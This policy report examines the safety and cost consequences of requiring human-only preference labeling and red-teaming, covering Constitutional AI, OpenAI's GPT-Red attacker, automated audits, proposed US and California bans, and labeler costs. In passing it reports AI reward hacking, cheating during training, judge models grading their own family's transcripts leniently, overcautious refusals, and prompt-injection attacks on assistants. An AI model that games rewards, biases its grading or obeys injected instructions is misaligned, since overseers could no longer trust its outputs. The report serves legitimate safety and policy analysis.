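# What it would cost in safety to require human-only feedback and red-teaming for frontier AI models

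## What are AI feedback and automated red-teaming, and what would replace them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two main phases. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text by training it on an enormous number of examples. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses harmful requests, such as one for help poisoning someone. Safety training, the part of post-training that deals with harm, depends on a very large number of small judgments about which answers are acceptable. Paid workers made those judgments for the first assistants, but AI models now make many of them.

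In AI feedback, one model judges the answers that another model learns from. Red-teaming means attacking a model before release to find harmful behavior. In automated red-teaming, a model writes the attacks, grades the results, or does both. These are common ways of using AI to improve AI, and some proposals to ban AI from improving AI are worded broadly enough to cover them. A developer under such a ban would need people to do this work instead. How much work that is depends on which steps models do now.

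### From one request to a trained model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a user asking a chatbot for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. This request is a convenient one to follow through training.

Developers pay people to write prompts that are likely to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, rather than wait for real users to send them. The model in training then answers each prompt twice. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the two answers differ. One may recommend an app for the job, while the other explains that breaking into the network would invade the neighbor's privacy. A labeler, meaning a person paid to judge, write or correct such material, reads both and marks the better one, and this mark is called a preference label.

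One label teaches a model next to nothing. Developers typically collect tens of thousands of them and use them to train a second model, the reward model, whose only job is to give any answer a score. In the standard version, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the scores have to predict the labelers' choices through this formula, where r(A) is the score of answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

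If the reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, it predicts that a labeler is equally likely to pick either one. When A scores two points higher, it predicts that the labeler will pick A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible.

The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the main model answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person needs to read these answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, describes the whole procedure in three steps: teach a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, then optimize the main model against the reward model. When people supply the preference labels, the procedure is called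 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The first of those steps also requires somebody to write or correct the example answers that the model imitates. After training, testers attack the finished model, and somebody reads the transcripts to see what went wrong. A person or a model can therefore do any of five jobs: writing prompts, judging answers, writing better answers, attacking the finished model and reading the transcripts.

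### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a model do the judging and rewriting. People still wrote down what counted as harmful, but only in a few worked examples and a "constitution" of short principles in plain English, sixteen for each of the method's two stages.

The first stage is self-critique. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which, when asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, names an invented app for doing it. The model is then told to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it replies that hacking a network is an invasion of privacy and possibly a crime. When told to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking the wifi. The researchers ran four rounds of this for every prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then discarded the critiques and trained a fresh pretrained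 model on the original prompts and revised answers, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful, and skipping the critique made little difference with the larger models.

In the second stage, a model supplied the preference labels. The model from the first stage wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model then received the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle, such as to choose the answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each letter, rather than only its choice, so a 60–40 preference entered the data as 60–40. In a variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100% every time.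 The researchers limited these to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained model tended to give extreme responses.

Bai and colleagues then trained a reward model on the labels and ran reinforcement learning against it, exactly as in RLHF. Because the labels come from a model, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

This training still involved people. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers also compared the finished models, and rated those trained with AI feedback at least as harmless as those trained with human feedback. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harm, and a pretrained model, shown a few examples, wrote another 140,335. For the reinforcement learning, the researchers added almost a million more model-written prompts, covering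 both harmlessness and helpfulness. People had written about 14% of the roughly 1.28 million prompts in that stage. The models trained on human labels for comparison used the same set, so they also relied heavily on model-written prompts.

One motive for the method was speed. When a developer changes its mind about what a good answer looks like, it can rewrite a principle and generate the labels again, whereas existing human labels still reflect the old instructions. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, had rewarded evasive answers to sensitive questions. After the company decided it wanted explanations instead, its reward models built on those labels probably kept favoring evasion.

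AI feedback is now used for much more than comparing pairs of answers. Lambert describes training with rubrics, which are checklists written for a single prompt, usually by a model. During reinforcement learning, a second model, called a judge model, scores each new answer against the checklist. Human labelers can compare answers in advance, and a reward model trained on their comparisons then scores new answers. But a person who replaced a judge model would have to score answers as fast as the training run produces them.

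### Attacker, target and judge

An automated red-teaming loop needs an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker is a model that writes attacks to achieve a goal, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, or getting an AI assistant with access to someone's email to send private files to a stranger. The target is the model under test, and it responds to each attack. The judge, which may be a model or a simple program, decides whether the attack worked, and the attacker uses the target's response to plan the next attempt. Developers can count the successful attacks to test the target, or use them as training data so that it learns to resist.

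OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a loop of the second kind. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, largely by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI trained it at the same time as a group of defender models. The attacker earned reward for causing a genuine failure, while the defenders earned reward for resisting attacks and for finishing their original task, because a model that refuses everything is very hard to attack but useless. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write attacks for training a production model, GPT-5.6. It does not make GPT-Red available to the public.

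OpenAI says it built the system because exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run and, though they turn up valuable examples, can't produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs. It also calls the approach a form of "self-improvement for safety", which is close to the wording that someone drafting a ban on AI improving AI would have in mind.

### What developers automated in 2026

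System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, outline current practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes the use of models at nearly every stage of training and testing. The training data included text generated by other models. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked a sample of episodes for cheating throughout reinforcement learning. For testing, Anthropic ran an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions per model, in which an investigator model probed the target in invented situations. The investigator could play the user, supply fake tools and their results, or rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scored every transcript on several dozen kinds of behavior. Anthropic also asked another Claude model to read its internal discussions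 and check whether the chapter on alignment summarized them fairly.

People were still involved, mostly at the start and end of the process. The audit's roughly 2,100 scenarios came from a largely handwritten list. Experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves, while the wider assessment generated tens of thousands. Anthropic also still hires crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Early in the training run, manual review showed that some practice tasks were rewarding the model for guessing passwords at login screens.

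OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, describes a similar mix of automated and human testing. Attacker models wrote the prompts for its fixed tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Half came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so that the test would measure more than the model's familiarity with one attacker. In tests on mental health and self-harm, simulated users held long conversations with the model. OpenAI also drew test cases from human red-teaming and from real use.

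Less is public about Google's models. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, the company's main model, and calls manual searching "slow and inefficient". The internal safety results in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations and exclude human evaluation and red-teaming.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier Anthropic system card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed the growing automation of evaluation among his concerns, because Claude was doing most of the evaluating. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them gives this concern some support, though the audit itself used a different Claude model as judge. Requiring human judges would at least remove that bias, but it might introduce others.

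### The human-only rule and its strict version

Under the requirement, called the human-only rule here, people supply every label and every test attack, but developers may still train a reward model on the human labels and use it. "Label" covers preference labels, scores, corrections, and answers written for a model to imitate. The table shows what the rule would change in each of the five places.

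| Work | What models do now | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | Write large numbers of prompts meant to provoke harm | People write the attacks; models could still write harmless practice prompts |
| Judging answers | Compare pairs using written principles, or score answers against rubrics | Labelers compare answers, and a reward model trained on their choices does the scoring |
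| Writing better answers | Critique and revise their own drafts | Labelers write or correct the examples |
| Attacking the finished model | Probe it over many turns and adapt to its replies | Human red-teamers hold the conversations |
| Reading transcripts | Score whole collections on dozens of behaviors | People read them, in full or by sample |

The rule would also ban combining human and AI work, which may be its most important feature. Lambert reports later research in which the best results came from sending the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model, and says that human data has not been completely replaced. Since developers already combine the two, the fair comparison is between people alone and people working with models. That is a harder test for the rule than comparing people with models alone.

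The strict human-only rule goes further and bars reward models as well. Under it, no trained model may judge or write anything used to train or test another. This would abolish RLHF, which relies on a reward model to judge another model's answers. Bai and colleagues observe that the reward in ordinary RLHF already comes from an AI model and not directly from people. RLHF has worked this way from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught software agents to play Atari games and simulated robots to move by asking people which of two short clips of behavior they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and a learned reward covered the rest. Without it, people would have had at least a hundred times as much to judge.

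Even under the strict version, developers could still train a model to imitate answers written by people. They could also use direct preference optimization, as long as people supplied the preference labels. This technique trains the model on those labels without a separate reward model. Lambert lists Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, among the models trained this way.

Neither version covers rewards that an ordinary program can compute, such as by running code against its tests or checking the final answer to a math problem, because such a program is not a trained model. Developers rely on these checks to make models better at mathematics and programming, but they can't be used to determine whether an answer about the neighbor's wifi is harmful. A rule about feedback alone would therefore restrict safety training more than some of the training that makes models more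 capable, unless the wider ban limited that capability training in other ways.

A ban that covered reward models would be far more expensive to comply with, and it would be a different policy from one that only required people to do the labeling and red-teaming. In this report, "human-only rule" means the version that allows reward models, unless the term includes the word "strict".

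## Would the proposed bans on AI improving AI cover them?

A ban on AI improving AI would make developers return to human labelers only if its wording covered the work they now give to models. The relevant work is supplying preference labels, writing example answers, finding attacks to use in training, and finding attacks only to test a model.

Read literally, only *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 policy plan, covers all the work that feeds into training. Three American bills instead address "recursive self-improvement", roughly meaning AI systems building better AI systems in a repeating cycle: Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act and California's SB 11 and SB 27. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regulate other things and would affect safety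 training mostly as a side effect. None of these proposals is law.

| Proposal | AI labels, AI-written examples and attacks used in training | Automated red-teaming used only for testing |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Covered by its words | Covered only on a broad reading |
| Khanna's bill | Covered on a broad reading | Not covered |
| SB 11 | Depends on how it defines recursive self-improvement | Probably not covered |
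| SB 27 | Limited rather than banned, on a broad reading | Might count toward a required minimum of safety work |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No separate rule, but a pause on all advanced development | No separate rule |
| MIRI's draft treaty | New training methods restricted, whoever supplies the labels | Probably not covered |

### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, sets out how governments could delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for about twenty years. One measure would bar AIs from playing a "major role" in improving AIs. The paper calls these AIs "found systems", meaning programs produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by hand.

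Readers on an online forum debated whether this definition covers nearly every current model. It almost certainly does, because training finds the billions of numbers inside a language model and nobody writes them by hand. Claude, GPT and Gemini are therefore all found systems, and so is a judge model that compares two answers.

The remaining doubt is over what counts as a "major role". In Constitutional AI, a model supplied every harmlessness label and wrote the revised answers, which is a major role in any ordinary sense. GPT-Red also played a major role, since it wrote attacks for training OpenAI's production model. A developer that sent the difficult comparisons to people and only the easy ones to a model would have a better case that the model's role was not major, though the model might still be supplying most of the labels.

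The wording also covers more than AI feedback. RLHF depends on a reward model, which is itself a found system even if people supplied every label used to train it. Taken literally, the measure comes close to the strict human-only rule. Miotti and colleagues were probably worried about runaway improvement, not reward models, but a regulator would have to start from the wording.

People in the field count safety training as "improving" a model, though a defender of current practice might object that teaching a model to refuse leaves its abilities unchanged. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a 2023 list called *Examples of AI Improving AI* that includes the replacement of human feedback by AI feedback. OpenAI calls its automated red-teaming "self-improvement for safety". Safety training also affects more than refusals. Bai and colleagues trained their model for harmlessness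 and helpfulness in the same run, so the updates that made it refuse to help with wifi hacking more often were also meant to make it a better assistant.

Testing is easier to defend, because an attacker model that only produces a report doesn't change the target. But developers act on these reports. If they hire people to write new training examples that fix a reported weakness, the attacker model has indirectly helped improve the target. If that counted as a major role, most automated testing would be illegal, which would be odd for a plan meant to make AI safer.

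### Khanna's ban on self-improving models

Khanna's bill has a narrower target. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web on September 29, describes the bill from a summary that Khanna had shared with CNBC. The Next Web had not seen the bill. The account that follows therefore relies on a journalist's paraphrase of a summary, and a difference of a few words in the bill could change the conclusion.

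The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or that autonomously change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

"Recursively" is the important word here. If one model labels a batch of answers and another model learns from them, the process isn't recursive, because it runs once and stops. But developers use each generation of models to help train the next. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to check for cheating while training Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it could use Fable and Mythos to do the same for their successors. A regulator could reasonably call this recursive when it continues over several generations. It is less clear whether it is *self*-improvement, since each model is a separate system, even though they all belong to the same company.

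Even the self-critique stage of Constitutional AI is an awkward fit for the bans, because the rewritten answers were used to train a fresh model, not the one that wrote them. GPT-Red is a closer match, since OpenAI trained the attacker and its defenders against each other. OpenAI's lawyers could point out that people designed the loop and decided when to end it, but the company's own description of the work as self-improvement would weaken that argument.

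The ban on models changing their objectives "on their own" does not seem to cover safety training with AI feedback. Much of the point of that training is to change a model's objectives, but the developer writes the principles, picks the judge and starts the training run. A model that rewrote its constitution and retrained itself without permission would be changing its objectives on its own.

Even if the ban did cover AI feedback, it would work more like a licensing system than a human-only rule. Stan reports that the agency would license training and deployment, audit frontier models and set standards for testing and human control, with independent auditors inside every frontier lab. Such an agency could approve AI feedback, perhaps with conditions. Until it was ready to do so, a cautious company might switch to human labels even if its lawyers thought the ban probably didn't apply, because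 people who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system would face criminal penalties.

### California's moratorium and its speed limits

The California bills appeared on December 7, 2026, the first day of the state's new legislative session. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), which reviews two of them, calls SB 11 an "outright moratorium" in passing. SB 11 appears to be State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement technology, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

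How much safety training such a pause would stop depends almost entirely on how the law defines what is paused. In three articles over two days, San Francisco Focal reporters gave several different descriptions of what the California bills would limit. These journalists' descriptions carry no legal weight, but a drafter could plausibly adopt any of them as a definition, and they would stop different amounts of safety training.

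The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) describes AI that can "improve itself without human intervention". That wording would not cover AI feedback, because people choose the principles and run the training. The article also describes a central aim of SB 27 as slowing companies' practice of using AI to train new AI models. That wording covers AI feedback, AI-written examples and any automated attacks that end up in the training data. The article defines recursive self-improvement as the process by which AI models build future AI models. This definition would probably cover AI feedback too, since supplying the labels for a model's training is arguably part of building it.

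A fourth version, in The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes AI systems building "more capable successors". Under this wording, a developer could argue that safety labels make the successor safer, not more capable. That argument works for a model trained only to refuse, but less well for GPT-Red's defender models, whose training also rewarded useful work, or for a training run in which one judge model scores both safety and coding.

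SB 27's stated purpose supports the narrower versions. Its author, State Senator Josh Becker, told reporters that the concern was "explosive growth in capabilities" beyond human control. Someone applying the bill for that purpose would have little reason to target models that grade refusals.

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is not a moratorium. According to Mowshowitz, who endorses it, its main tools are limits on the share of computing power that goes to AI research and development, minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before new models can help with AI research and development, and possibly limits on how fast or how far capabilities may advance. The bill would apply only to the largest developers. Becker spoke of the five labs moving fastest but didn't name them.

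The state's emergency services office would set and adjust the limits. The San Francisco Focal describes a quarterly review of both the cap and the delay. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Developers would also publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on how they divide their computing power. The reports would cover risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal.

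SB 27 could encourage or discourage AI feedback, depending on how the feedback is classified. Suppose a developer has a judge model score a million answers to requests for harmful help. If that counts as risk mitigation, it would help the developer meet its minimum, and the bill would reward more AI feedback on safety. If it counts as research and development, it would use up part of a capped allowance. The same judge might also score harmful requests and programming tasks in a single run, and someone would then have to divide the run between the two categories. Developers would have an obvious motive to label as much as possible "risk mitigation", so the independent evaluators would need a rule for mixed runs. Neither the press accounts of the bill nor White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* mentions one.

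A cap on computing power would also slightly favor human labelers, who use almost none, over a judge model, which uses some for every answer it reads. Replacing the judge model with people would only reduce computing use by a limited amount, because the main model still has to write the answers and learn from the scores. A developer short of computing power might just as easily cut the number of judgments.

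The delay could matter more. The San Francisco Focal describes a waiting period before companies may use new models internally to train others. A developer could still use an older model as its judge, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8. But it would lose its best judge for some months, and if newer judges notice harms that older ones miss, the next model's training would be worse. It is also unclear whether a specialized model that the public never sees, such as the attacker GPT-Red, would count as a new frontier model.

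According to The San Francisco Focal, the emergency services office could also restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. Read literally, that power could extend to automated testing such as Anthropic's automated audit, which is automated research on AI. But the same office could require developers to devote more computing power to risk mitigation. Automated audits are one of the easiest ways to do that, so restricting them would undermine the office's own requirement.

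AB 1, another bill from the same day, takes a gentler approach by strengthening SB 53, California's existing disclosure law for frontier developers. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it would add evaluators based inside the companies, toughen enforcement, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. A developer under AB 1 might have to explain its use of AI feedback to an evaluator, which is much less demanding than having to replace that feedback with human feedback.

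### Proposals that limit capability or research

The Sanders–Casar bill classifies AI systems by what they can do, regardless of how developers trained them. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could easily be modified to have them. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems, and individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

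"Match" is a much lower bar than "exceed". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report based on the bill, describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The September 3 announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". If the bill does use "match", a regulator might decide that some existing models, or slightly more capable ones, already qualify. Their developers could not make them legal by replacing AI labels with human ones, because the ban would be based on what the models can do.

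The bill would affect ordinary safety training mainly through its second measure, a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The pause would stop both human and AI labeling for new advanced models. The summary does not define advanced development precisely enough to show whether developers could still retrain a released model, as they often need to when someone finds a new way around its refusals.

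The bill might still allow AI feedback and red-teaming, at least under supervision. According to its summary, the agency would oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. Removing a capability normally takes more training, and checking that it is gone takes more attacks on the model. The summary doesn't specify whether people or models may do that work, so the agency would presumably decide. The bill may never pass, however, as Cappelletti notes that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

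MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits the size of training runs and includes an article on restricted research. The article is aimed at research that would make advanced AI systems easier to build, for instance by improving training methods. It applies equally to human and AI researchers. A developer that kept to a permitted model size and a known method of AI feedback could fairly claim to be outside it. A team that invented a better form of AI feedback could not, at least if its method also made models more capable, and neither could a team that invented a better form of RLHF that used only human labels.

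The treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill could both restrict AI development far more severely than a human-only rule, but neither would create much new demand for human labelers, because they would slow or stop the training that needs the labels.

### How China regulates the labelers

China's standards for generative AI instead set duties for the people who label and review training data. TC260-003, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, requires providers to train and assess labelers before letting them work. Nobody may both label and review data on the same task. Providers must also distinguish labels that teach a model to do its job from labels that concern safety. They need only check a sample of each batch of the first kind by hand, but at least one reviewer must approve every safety label.

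TC260-003 has providers check their training data and their models' answers by combining manual sampling with automated keyword filters and models that classify text as, for example, harmful or harmless. A later national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, deals specifically with the security of data annotation for generative AI. It took effect in November 2025 and is recommended, not compulsory.

Requiring people to review every safety label would be expensive at the scale of Constitutional AI, but a model could still propose the labels as long as a person approved each one. The human-only rule would forbid this because a model would make the first judgment.

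## How much would it cost to have people do all the labeling?

Human preference labels are cheap for a frontier developer. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one costs about $1 and sometimes more than $10, so a million might cost less than a large developer earns in a day. The developer would struggle to have people grade every answer during reinforcement learning, mostly because the training run would have to wait for their grades.

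Lambert estimates that an AI label costs less than a cent and a human label at least $1, which makes people at least a hundred times as expensive. The gap may be somewhat smaller now, because Lambert's example of an AI judge is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and a newer model that reasons at length before it answers would probably cost more per label. But even at ten cents a label, AI would cost a tenth as much as the cheapest human label.

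### What labelers earn

Pay depends mostly on what the labeler knows. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) gives a range from $15 an hour for beginners to more than $500 for experts. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters offer physicists $170 an hour and software engineers up to $120. Rates within a field also vary widely by platform. In a December 4, 2026 comparison of advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance, *The AI Training Rate Card* (AITraining.jobs) lists a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

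Developers also pay the company that recruits the labelers. Mercor, one of the largest such companies, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its customers therefore pay roughly $1.50 for every dollar of wages.

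Suppose one comparison takes two minutes. A copywriter paid $45 an hour would earn $1.50 for it, and the developer would pay $2.25. (The $45 is the starting rate in an advertisement described in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a magazine feature.) At the same markup, the comparison would cost the developer $8.50 with a physicist paid $170 an hour and $20 with an attorney paid $400. Lambert's range is therefore about right for short answers, but some safety judgments take much longer. If an expert paid $170 an hour needs half an hour to judge whether a long answer about a virus would really help someone make a weapon, that label would cost the developer about $128.

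### The market for human data

Developers already buy human data on a large scale. Lu cites a 2025 TIME investigation that estimated each major frontier lab's spending at roughly $1 billion a year. The market has grown quickly since then, at least judging by Mercor, whose annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million that September, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). 茄子 reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

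Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, warns that Mercor's revenue figures are gross, meaning they include the money that goes straight to contractors. The gross figure is the useful one here because it is what developers pay. In November, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

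The workforce is large too. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story. That averages about $133 each a day, so many of them probably work only a few hours. Surge AI has more than a million labelers and experts, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*.

A human-only rule would therefore expand an existing industry. But much of that industry probably works on making models more useful, not safer. Foody, who runs Mercor, writes that labs "want models that do economically valuable work". The rule would also stop the teams that train models for such work from using AI labels, so they would compete with safety teams for human labelers. Prices would probably rise, so estimates at today's prices are more likely to be too low than too high.

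### A dataset of 1.5 million comparisons

Labeling a preference dataset of 1.5 million comparisons would cost $1.5 million to $15 million with human labelers and about $15,000 with an AI judge. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. That is about $7.7 million an hour, so the highest human labeling cost would equal about two hours' revenue. Replacing only the 182,831 AI comparisons in *Constitutional AI* with human ones would cost between $183,000 and $1.8 million.

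The size is illustrative, but Meta has already collected nearly that many. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes an open model Meta released that year, reports 1,418,091 human comparisons. Labelers wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, picked the better one and marked how much better it was. For safety work, separate instructions told them to concentrate on adversarial prompts, and they also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 35% of the safety comparisons, neither answer was safe, so the labeler was only choosing the less harmful one.

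The average comparison, including the conversation and both answers, contained about 1,030 tokens, or roughly 770 words, which takes a little over three minutes to read. If writing prompts and holding the conversations brought the average to five minutes, the whole dataset took about 118,000 hours. Meta collected it in fourteen weekly batches, so the work would have required the equivalent of about 210 full-time workers over that period, which is a big but ordinary project for a large company.

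A developer would have to keep adding to such a dataset, because training leads the main model to give kinds of answers that the labelers never saw. *Llama 2* warns that the reward model's accuracy can then fall quickly. Meta therefore collected new comparisons from the latest version of the main model before each round of training, and went through five versions. Buying 1.5 million new comparisons five times a year would cost $7.5 million to $75 million. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the $1 billion that TIME estimated a major lab spends on human data each year.

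Smaller organizations would feel the cost much more. Lambert says that cheap AI feedback let many people experiment with RLHF methods they could not afford before. Data companies also give priority to customers with large budgets or famous names, so a university group, which could least afford the labels, could also wait longest for them. Even if a human-only rule covered only frontier developers, it might raise prices for everyone else.

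### Grading every answer in a training run

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than a preference dataset contains. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps, and at each step the model answers 512 prompts 16 times each. It would produce about 82 million answers. If people graded every answer directly, at two minutes each, they would need about 2.7 million hours, or about 1,400 working years.

| | Human judgments | Hours of work | Cost with people | Cost with an AI judge |
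|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset | 1.5 million | 50,000 | $1.5 million to $15 million | About $15,000 |
| Grading every answer directly | 82 million | 2.7 million | $82 million to $820 million | About $820,000 |
| Grading every answer with a reward model trained on human labels | 1.5 million | 50,000 | $1.5 million to $15 million, plus computing | Not applicable |

These sizes are illustrative too, and real runs vary a lot. Ordinary programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding. The table also uses Lambert's price per comparison for single grades, which might cost a little less.

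The richest developers could afford the lower end of that bill, but the delay would be harder to accept. The training algorithm updates the model after every step, and the updated model produces the next answers, so labelers can't work ahead. Each step would contain 8,192 answers, or about 273 hours of reading. With 1,000 people grading around the clock, a step would take about 16 minutes and the run nearly four months, and expensive chips would sit idle for most of that time.

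To finish a single training run in two weeks, the developer would need 8,192 people grading at all times. With 40-hour weeks, it would have to employ more than 34,000 people, which is more than Mercor's entire active workforce.

A developer could reduce the work by using human graders only for prompts that raise a safety question. If one prompt in ten did, the work would fall to about 140 working years and the cost to between $8 million and $82 million. About 3,400 people could finish it in two weeks. A determined company could do that for a single run, but researchers usually try many settings before they choose one, and every trial would need the graders again.

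### What a reward model saves, and what it loses

The human-only rule allows a reward model, so people would not have to grade all 82 million answers. They would label 1.5 million comparisons, and a reward model trained on those labels would score the answers. Human labeling would again cost between $1.5 million and $15 million. Only the strict human-only rule would require people to grade answers directly for reinforcement learning on safety.

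The saving reduces accuracy, because a reward model reproduces its labelers' judgments imperfectly. When Meta tested its safety reward model on comparisons held out from training, the model agreed with the labelers 64.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That figure looks worse than it is. The reward model agreed with the labeler on 94.3% of pairs where the labeler had marked one answer "significantly better", but on only 55.3% of pairs the labeler could hardly separate. *Llama 2* argues that the clear pairs matter most for training, and notes that people also agree less on the close ones. Still, the reward model got about one in eighteen of the clear pairs wrong, and some close pairs matter for safety too. An answer that politely declines to help with the neighbor's wifi but mentions a useful tool in passing can look almost as good as one that only declines.

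Replacing the reward model with an AI judge would not have helped Meta in 2023. Its researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to choose the better answer in the same safety pairs, and it agreed with the labelers only 58.1% of the time. This is evidence for the human-only rule, though not very strong evidence today, because the labelers had followed Meta's guidelines while GPT-4 received only a one-line question, and judge models have improved a great deal since 2023. Reward models have probably improved too, since Meta found that larger ones trained on more labels were more accurate, with no sign yet of a limit.

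Another problem appears during training. Reinforcement learning also favors answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, which is known as reward hacking. Meta's defense was to subtract a penalty from each score:

reward = score − β × D

Here D measures how far the model's word choices have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. A larger β reduces how much the model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but also how much it can learn.

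Reward hacking can happen with either human or AI labels, because models can exploit the mistakes of both kinds of judge. But under the human-only rule, a developer would have to wait for people to produce new labels before it could correct a mistake.

### Waiting for new labels

New human labels currently take weeks to arrive. According to Lambert, a typical preference data contract lasts six weeks, with a delivery each week. Teams spend the first weeks working out the instructions, and they expect to discard more of the early batches because the quality is poor. They hope to see the data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. For coding, mathematics and other areas in high demand, they also have to book labelers weeks in advance. A small contract costs around $500,000.

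Delays also waste money. Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until customers threatened legal or financial action. A team that isn't ready for its data can't easily postpone the labeling, because the vendor has already scheduled its workers, and labels on an old version of the model become less useful over time. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on datasets that never went into a final model.

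Suppose a developer decides its model has been too cautious with nurses who ask about dangerous doses of medicine. With AI feedback, it could rewrite a principle and relabel 1.5 million comparisons for about $15,000. If people had to do the relabeling, the change might take two months or more to reach users. The same delay would be more dangerous after someone discovered a new way around the model's refusals.

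But much of this delay comes from the way developers buy labels, and a rich company could pay to avoid it. A permanent team of 1,000 labelers earning $45 an hour, hired through a vendor that adds its usual margin, would cost about $135 million a year. At two minutes per comparison, the team could label 1.5 million comparisons in just over a week. This is the best reply to the claim that human labeling is inherently too slow, at least for preference datasets.

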